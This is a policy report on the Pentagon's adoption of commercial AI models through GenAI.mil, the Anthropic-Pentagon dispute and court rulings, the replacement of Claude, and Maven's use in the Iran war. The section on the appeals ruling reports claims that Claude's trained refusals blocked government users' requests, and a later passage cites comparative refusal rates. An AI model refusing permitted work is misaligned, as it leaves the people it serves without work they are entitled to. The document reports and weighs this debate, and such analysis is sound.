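The 30-day target starts at a model's public release, so only Gemini 3.1 Pro can be measured against it. Karen Dahut, Google's head of public-sector business, said that portal users received the model "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). That is about 26 days past the target. But users had already spent several weeks with the model in preview. If the preview lasted four weeks and counts as deployment, the Pentagon met the target. Hegseth's memorandum does not define "deployed", so either answer is defensible.

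The Pentagon did not name the model version when it announced the launches of ChatGPT Mil and Grok. The 203 and 252 days measure how long it took to add a new supplier, not how long it takes to update a model already on the portal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available on Amazon's cloud in early June, so if ChatGPT Mil opened with that model or an older one, the model had been public for at least 12 weeks. If it opened with a newer model, the delay could have been much shorter.

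Google's models reached military users 148 days after its prototype agreement, xAI's after 413 days and OpenAI's after 441 days. These figures probably overstate the delay because the agreements also covered other work.

The eight weeks Gemini 3.1 Pro took to arrive are the best guide to future updates, because the supplier, cloud and portal were already in place. If Google released a new top model every 90 days and each took eight weeks to arrive, portal users would be without the newest version for 56 days out of every 90. However, the eight-week figure comes from one update by one supplier, and later updates may have been faster.

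The clearance column is empty because the Pentagon has said that each product is accredited at level 5 but not when an official signed the accreditation. Without those dates, nobody outside the department can tell how long each product waited for approval and how long it then waited for servers, training or a launch event.

### The deadline for the priority projects

Hegseth's January strategy also gave the department until July 2026 to demonstrate its seven leading projects, which it calls pace-setting projects. This deadline did not depend on a developer's release date. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Chief Digital and AI Office, described the projects in May in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

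| Project | Purpose | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Generative AI for the whole workforce | In use since December 2025 |
| Agent Network | AI agents in command systems such as Maven | Launch announced in June 2026 |
| Swarm Forge | Teams of people and machines | Office had invited proposals by May 2026 |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation and testing with AI | |
| Open Arsenal | Faster use of intelligence in operations | |
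| Project Grant | More active and better explained deterrence | |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | |

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* on August 18 that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. By early December, no second source for the missed deadline and no Pentagon account of the demonstrations had surfaced.

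Kane and Chaudhry's claim about the deadline is plausible for some projects but too broad, and they do not say which projects were late. GenAI.mil had been in use for seven months by July, and the department announced the launch of Agent Network on June 26 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). That announcement may mean only that work had started, so it does not prove that anyone saw a demonstration. Kane and Chaudhry also incorrectly state that Memorandum 11 requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, which is a reason to seek a second source for their claim about the deadline.

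If the silence reflects slow progress, Ender's Foundry matters most for review, because better simulation could let testers run far more trials in the same time.

### What users received

Use of the portal has grown quickly. Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, said in June that the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). CDAO (2026) put the figure at over 1.6 million on June 26, and Kelley reported almost 1.7 million on July 2 (*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The total was still about 1.7 million when ChatGPT and Grok arrived. By September 24, the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

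The rise after August may mean that staff had been waiting for ChatGPT or Grok, but the August figure counts everyone who had ever joined, while the September figure covers only one week. Michael said that his 1.5 million people used AI "every day", which is hard to believe because, more than two months later, only 1.7 million had ever joined. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, calculated that 1.5 million was about 43 per cent of the workforce and noted that the quality of the resulting work was unproven.

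Pentagon officials offer examples of time saved. Michael said that a report to Congress could take five hours of staff time instead of 200, and a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting of work statements "from weeks to hours". Officials chose these examples, and nobody has published a comparison with similar teams that had no AI. The examples do suggest that the main loss from a delay on this portal is staff time. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

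Office work can still affect operations. One OpenAI official suggested that military logisticians might use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requirements, which is close to what the convoy planners do. Few users have been trained to spot errors in such work. In June, Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one in 30 users by his count, and that there was a waiting list.

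The secure products also lack standard commercial features. Michael said the department was "trying to catch up" to what is basic in the commercial world. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Department of War promised more features "sequenced over time".

Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the Gemini version in more detail in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, which he wrote in a personal capacity after Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived. The portal could not remember earlier conversations, produce a downloadable spreadsheet, or reach email and the department's SharePoint files. It was slower than commercial services, and its connection for other software often failed. Schaeffer thought the missing memory might be a security measure. If so, users got the new model sooner because engineers left out functions that would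 have needed more checking. The links to email and files also raise interoperability questions, so adding them later will create more work for reviewers even if the model stays the same.

Users are also building their own AI agents on the portal, which takes little coding experience. By April they had made more than 100,000. Checking each one for ten minutes would take one person working full time about nine years, and the department's Responsible AI Division had three people in February. A model update can change how all of those agents behave at once. The portal has authority to operate at level 5, but that approval covers the security of the system the agents run on. It does not show that an agent built to sort fuel requests sorts them correctly.

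### Whether review caused the wait

One explanation for the long waits is that security reviewers refused to be rushed. Nextgov reported that ChatGPT Mil opened after months of security testing. A former defence official who took part in such tests called the preparation "arduous" and said that a product has to satisfy both the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and the NSA. DISA builds the separate environment in which the model runs, while the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. Hegseth had demanded speed since January and had a board that could waive the department's own security steps, yet ChatGPT took until the end of August. No public evidence shows that anyone asked for a waiver.

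The other explanation, that contracts and engineering took most of the time, fits more of the dates. Work on a ChatGPT version for controlled unclassified information began only in February 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI's prototype agreement. Security testing of that version cannot explain this delay, because nobody had started building it. Engineers then had to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, and prepare the data. Computing capacity was short enough that Michael called for more, and the Pentagon requested nearly $30 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand and modernise its AI computing.

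The shared launch date supports the same conclusion. The Pentagon announced Grok seven weeks before ChatGPT, and the two came from different companies, but both opened to users on August 31. Two separate reviews are unlikely to have finished together by chance. Officials may have held one product back for a joint launch, or both may have been waiting for the same infrastructure.

Claude is the clearest case of a contract problem. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that officials had said in December that Claude would join the portal, but the dispute over Anthropic's usage limits derailed the plan. Speed also varied by route. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI and other companies for classified networks, almost four months before ChatGPT reached the unclassified portal.

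Engineering and review are hard to separate fully. According to the former official, the NSA looks for weaknesses while the other agency is still building, so fixing the faults that testers find delays the engineering. Design choices also affect how much there is to review. Dahut said Google gets its products accredited faster than competitors because it separates government users by software inside its commercial cloud, instead of building separate data centres for them. Google sells that cloud and so has an interest in the claim, but the dates are consistent with it. Gemini was the first model on the portal and is the only one whose update time is known.

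Security assessment probably slowed ChatGPT and Grok somewhat, but the public dates are not enough to determine by how much. The dates are even weaker evidence that the other reviews were not relaxed. None of the launch announcements mentions an ethics review, an interoperability certification or an operational test.

### Elapsed time and thoroughness

The dates alone don't show how much of a 203-day delay was spent on testing. It could include 190 days of waiting for servers and 13 days of testing, or 20 days of waiting and 183 of testing. Testers learn nothing about a model while it waits in a queue, and what they learn from testing depends on what they test. For example, the NSA could spend six months trying to break into the portal without checking whether ChatGPT can read a fuel report.

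A short delay can be just as misleading. Gemini opened to military users on the day of the announcement, so any testing took place before the public heard about it.

Very short intervals can rule out slow tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made this argument about the 2025 agreements, pointing out that testing and risk assessment normally take significantly longer than the department took to award them. The department answered that it would assess risks during the prototype work. An official declined to say more about whether or how anyone had vetted the four companies' models beforehand. A long interval does not show that testing took place. A department that waits eight months has had time for a week-long exercise with real users but may never have held one.

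Outsiders can't judge how thorough the testing was without the test plan for each version, the number of trials, the faults testers found, and what engineers did about them. The Pentagon has published none of these for any product on GenAI.mil.

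## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a case study

Claude never reached GenAI.mil because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed on how the department could use it. The dispute began over contract wording, but by autumn 2026 it had led to two conflicting court rulings, and the Pentagon had replaced Claude in most of its classified work. Much of the evidence comes from the lawsuits, in which each side chose the facts that helped its case, but some of the most useful facts are undisputed.

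### Claude on classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 it cleared Claude for data at impact levels 4 and 5, and the prototype agreement followed in July.

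Anthropic limited what Claude would do in three ways. It trained the model to refuse some tasks. It added monitoring software, which could intervene in the commercial version but only recorded risk scores in Claude Gov, where Anthropic could not see them. It also set a usage policy, which customers accepted by contract. The policy for defence users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

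Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans and could not read the department's prompts, so it relied on the department to keep its word.

### The breakdown of February 2026

In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage limit and accept "all lawful uses". (Hegseth's January memorandum later extended a similar demand to all AI service contracts.) Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March.

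Amodei had a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

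Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

### One label under two laws

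Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two statutes. Section 3252 of the defence code lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. Section 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law, lets the head of any agency bar a supplier from contracts and subcontracts. Challenges under section 4713 must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

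The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. According to the text in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. On April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that the label therefore still stopped contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

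### The California ruling

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government's entire justification was contained in a four-page memorandum by Michael. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. A deployed Claude model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

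The government's lawyers then changed their argument, saying the real worry was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that the department decides whether to deploy it, and that many other suppliers could tamper with an update in the same way.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers also said their concern about tampering would remain whatever the contract's terms, which Lin took as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have spared the company. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", which is hard to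 reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth was required to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none was available. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

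The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

### The appeals ruling

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contractual bans covered an overseas military operation then under way. The department was therefore unsure whether Claude would work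 when needed.

The majority's argument does not depend on Anthropic having remote access to Claude, because a refusal that Anthropic trains into a model remains when the model is deployed on a classified network. The evidence that discredited Michael's main claim therefore does not undermine the majority's argument.

The incidents behind the designation are less convincing. The refusals that Lin described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The majority's best answer is that a department at war should not have to find out during an operation whether its supplier objects.

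On free speech, Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the two. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

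The timing cannot settle the question, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both the refusal and the public criticism. Lin's other evidence is more useful, especially Michael's own explanation of why the risk had grown.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free speech question.

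| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk under that law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other actions under review | Trump's order; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a refused contract term |
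| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it had no chance to respond first | Yes, it had prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The designation stands |

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. It is hard to call an American company an adversary for openly refusing a contract term, but the wording "any person" gives the government more room. Lin also had to judge Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which looks much more like punishment than a decision to stop buying one product does. But the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events about the motive for the designation itself.

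Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that Hegseth had justified skipping advance notice with one sentence about urgency. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress had explained which threats it meant.

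The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

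### Who should decide how the model is used

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and defence secretary, unlike a software company, answer to voters and Congress for how the military fights, and that an officer with minutes to act cannot wait while a supplier interprets its usage policy. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders proposed at a December 4 meeting that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either ban. If that is accurate, the proposal would have given Anthropic a say in individual operations, whatever the company intended. Amodei denied wanting such a say and said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

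Anthropic's best argument is that a developer has seen its model fail in ways that a buyer may not discover for months. Manufacturers often state what a product cannot safely do, and a company can decline to sell for a use it thinks is dangerous. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The department did not have to accept that judgement, since it could buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

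The two bans raise different kinds of question. Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is largely a factual question, which independent testers can answer better than either side's negotiators, though their answer could change with the next model. Testing cannot settle whether the government should be allowed to carry out lawful mass surveillance with AI, and Amodei might worry more about a model that did it perfectly. Congress has a much better claim to decide that question than a supplier or a defence secretary, and Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, would also leave it to Congress.

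### Replacing Claude

At the beginning of May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements that let eight companies deploy AI on its classified networks for lawful operational purposes. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The eight are not equivalent substitutes for Claude, since SpaceX now owns xAI, which makes Grok, while Oracle and Amazon Web Services are better known for cloud services that run other companies' models. Even with these agreements, each model still needs security approval and testing for each use.

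Moving the work took longer. On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, as Vincent reported. Work on Maven, the targeting system, had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. Michael was the official in charge of the change, and his forecast does not show that the work finished on time.

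The 90 per cent figure is also a spoken estimate, and it could refer to systems, users or contracts. It came 195 days after Trump and Hegseth ordered the change. The chief information officer's 180-day deadline had passed in early September, so some work was late by that measure, although Lin's March order may have suspended part of the deadline.

The figure measures how much work has been moved and doesn't show whether the replacement models passed any tests. By Anthropic's undisputed account, the department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before it entered service. They ran security tests, gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Applying the same procedure to the replacements would have produced the most important evidence here, a comparison of each new model with Claude on the same military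 tasks. Michael's evidence that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT is much weaker.

### What replacing a model requires

Suppose the convoy planners' assistant runs on Claude and the headquarters has to switch to another company's model. Its engineers would start by revising the prompts, the standing instructions that the software sends with every request, because they wrote them for Claude by trial and error. An instruction that makes Claude list its assumptions briefly may make another model write two pages of them or leave them out. The new model may also accept less text at once, so the engineers may have to split long fuel reports into sections.

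Engineers then have to connect the interfaces. Each developer has its own format for letting a model search a database or call another program, so they need an adapter to translate between that format and the headquarters' software. Modular open architecture confines most of the work to that adapter, but testers still have to check the content of the messages as well as their format.

Security approval depends on where the new model runs. If the same approved cloud offers it, the work is much the same as for a new version of Claude. A different cloud needs new network connections and more checks. A supplier new to classified work may first need a facility clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months, far longer than the Pentagon allowed for replacing Claude. This gave the department a strong reason to turn to companies already cleared.

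The officers also need training, because what they know about Claude's mistakes may mislead them about the new model's. A short course can explain the new controls, but officers will learn the new model's mistakes only by working through problems with known answers.

The last job is to test both models on the same problems. Suppose Claude solves 270 of the 300 stored convoy problems and the replacement solves 279, a difference of three percentage points. Suppose also that the replacement solves 21 problems that Claude failed and fails 12 that Claude solved. If *b* and *c* are these two counts and *n* is the number of problems, the standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or about 1.9 percentage points here. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 6.7 points, so the new model may be no better.

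The 12 new failures deserve the closest attention because officers have learned to trust the assistant on those problems, and an average score would not identify them.

Comparing a replacement model with Claude is easiest while both are available. Trump's six-month phase-out gave the Pentagon time to do this, but several civilian agencies had no such period. The Office of Personnel Management, for instance, blocked Claude immediately, so its staff could compare a replacement only with any Claude answers they had saved.

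### How interchangeable the models proved

The Pentagon showed that it could replace a frontier model within months, even in a targeting system and during a war. That is faster than many people would expect of defence software, but it took more than six times as long as the department's 30-day target. The project also had high priority and large suppliers competing for the work, so a small programme with two engineers would probably take longer.

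Contractors had a harder time. Trade associations told Lin's court that members had to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts, and that the government had given them no clear guidance on products containing Anthropic's technology. One of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. These accounts come from Anthropic and groups that supported it, but engineers would expect the problems they describe.

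The department could buy another model and keep operating, but there is little reason to think the models behaved alike. Michael said that the new models had "different attributes depending on the mission". In WARBENCH's controlled tests, GPT-5.4 Pro refused military scenarios more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Those were public versions, and military versions may refuse less. But the department left Claude because it might refuse a task, so it had good reason to measure how often any replacement refused.

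Sometimes the surrounding software matters more than the choice of model. One US official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections to email and other software, which a different model would not fix.

### Reliance on one supplier

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and that this would have been a mistake even without the dispute because another developer could have overtaken Anthropic. His description is too sweeping, since Gemini was already on GenAI.mil and the Army War College had tried GPT-4o on a classified network. But the long migration shows how deeply the classified work depended on Claude, and Hegseth had to ask for six more months of service from a company he was calling a security risk.

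One objection to using several suppliers is that it requires more review. If a department uses one model for ten purposes, receives four new versions a year and tests each version for every use, it needs 40 rounds of testing annually. With three models used and updated in the same way, it needs 120. The Responsible AI Division and the operational test office were already short of staff. Unless testing grows with the number of suppliers, the department will depend less on one company but run more models that nobody has checked properly.

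A sensible compromise is one main model and one tested spare for each important use. The convoy planners could run their 300 problems on both whenever either changes, and hold an occasional exercise with the spare. This would double the number of test rounds instead of tripling it, and the headquarters would already know how the spare performs if it had to switch. An agreement with a second company provides much less protection if nobody has tried its model for the same work.

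### A security finding as bargaining pressure

During a contract negotiation, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not accept his terms by a deadline. Michael wrote the risk assessment one working day after Hegseth announced its result. By contrast, the department had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting its clearance. Speed alone does not make a finding wrong, but this one relied on a claim about remote access that Anthropic could have corrected if anyone had asked.

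A serious reply, drawn from the majority's reasoning, is that a contract term can itself be a security matter if it leaves commanders unsure whether a tool will work. A risk can be real even if it is negotiable. For example, if a supplier refused to fix a dangerous flaw, a buyer could reasonably threaten to exclude the supplier until the flaw was fixed. Officials may also fear that a few hundred test prompts will miss a refusal that appears once in a thousand requests.

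This justifies a decision to stop using Claude better than it justifies the designation. The department could have ended its contracts, refused new versions or told its main contractors to use another model. Government lawyers argued that ordinary procurement powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed out that Michael had not raised this in his memorandum and that existing rules restrict subcontractors. The appeals court's decision means the designation is lawful for now, but it does not make Michael's memorandum a good security assessment.

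Using the label this way also makes it less informative. A programme manager who sees that a supplier is labelled a supply-chain risk needs to know whether its software may contain hostile code or its executives turned down a contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The association represents technology companies and had backed Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in a narrower reading. Still, Michael cited Anthropic's question about a military operation as increasing the risk. Other developers may decide it is safer not to ask, and reviewers would then lose warnings from the people who know the models best.

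### Developers' limits and ethics review

For about two years, Anthropic banned two uses of Claude, which spared the Pentagon's own reviewers from having to evaluate them. A lawyer who read the contract would have seen that Claude was not allowed to control a lethal autonomous weapon, so no one had to assess whether it was reliable enough to do so. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the department has to make that judgement itself.

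Yet a contractual ban is a poor substitute for review. Anthropic could not see whether the department was complying. It could also have loosened the policy without asking Congress or the public, and it had already dropped most of its other limits in the negotiations. A ban also gives a commander no information about how a model performs in a permitted use, such as ranking targets for a person to approve. The Pentagon can fairly argue that decisions about weapons belong in public law and military policy, where they apply to every supplier.

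How much the department loses therefore depends on which checks remain. For autonomous weapons, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 remains, though the deputy secretary can waive it. For surveillance, legal review can stop only illegal uses, so it does not replace Anthropic's ban, which was meant to cover uses that are still legal.

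## Use in the Iran war and what it can show about testing

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. On the first morning of the attack, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Most of the published evidence points to old records and hurried checking as the cause, rather than untested AI.

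### From sensor data to a strike order

Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System around a shared map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses company documents, official demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to reconstruct how the system works. By 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, and it has since added more.

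| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Keep the underlying records accurate |
| Detect | Image-recognition models find objects and draw a yellow box around each | Check the labels |
| Assess | Language-model tools answer questions, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections | Select a target |
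| Match | An algorithm ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one |
| Strike | Passes on the order and shows video of the result | Give the order and judge the effect |

This sequence suits a vehicle that a drone has just spotted. A building on a pre-war list, however, starts as an entry in an intelligence database, where its type is already labelled. If the label is wrong, the image-recognition step may never check it.

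Sources disagree about what Claude did in the war. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Both could be true if Claude sorted candidate targets that came from another source. Grok may also have been used in the strikes. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that the government had acknowledged using it. CSIS names Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language model, so Grok probably ran in another system.

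### Targets proposed and targets struck

The best-known figure from the war, 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, appears in published accounts with two different meanings.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets generated and put in order of priority | Kane and Chaudhry |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck with Maven's help | CSIS |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Strikes, from Pentagon data | Kane and Chaudhry |

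If both first-day figures were right, people accepted almost everything the system proposed, which would be a strong sign that they trusted it too much. More likely, reporters used one number for both. The Pentagon has not published how many proposals its staff rejected, which would be the most direct evidence of whether human checking made a difference.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That comparison is about speed, and neither it nor the table shows how many targets were correct.

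### The strike on the school in Minab

Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. In April, an Iranian prosecutor announced a death toll of 156, replacing an earlier official figure of 168. A teacher who survived said a second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. By about 2017, new walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website, but American databases still listed the site as a military facility.

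The fullest account of why the site was targeted comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people who planned the strike. Staff loaded the old entry into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they thought it would. The pace of the opening attack also left less time to confirm targets further.

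People may have overridden warnings too. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an interest in the story, but O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) also lists ignored warnings among the causes US officials gave the press.

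Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. This is a reasonable defence if Maven worked as specified, but it leaves open whether the specification was adequate for a system that recommends targets.

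In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. It is plausible that he did not know, since Anthropic could not read the department's prompts. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the target.

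The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures going back years, Egypt Independent reported. By September the full report had been nearly complete for months, according to Bloomberg's sources. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the November 3 midterm elections. O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

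A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Reviews of the combined system before the war

Central Command used a system that combined Palantir's software, image-recognition models, Claude, several intelligence databases and the staff who worked with them. The public evidence of pre-war review mostly concerns individual parts of the system or earlier versions of it.

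The best-known assessment comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The exercises almost certainly took place without Claude, because Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership to put it on classified networks only in November 2024.

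Other evidence covers individual components of the system. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The models may have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic says the department also tested each new Claude model. Policy required the platform to have an authority to operate, so an official presumably signed one.

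CSIS's detailed description of Maven mentions no ethics review, interoperability certification or independent operational test of the combined system. The Pentagon may have carried out all three and classified the results. The deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a formal acquisition programme only on March 9, more than a week into the war.

No member of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site of the Minab school before the missiles were launched. Bloomberg's sources said that these teams had shrunk by about 90 per cent over recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Their review does not depend on AI, and a better test of Claude would not have replaced it.

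### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to look for a problem because the machine did not flag one. If the officials' account is right, the users who expected Maven to flag stale records made the second kind of error.

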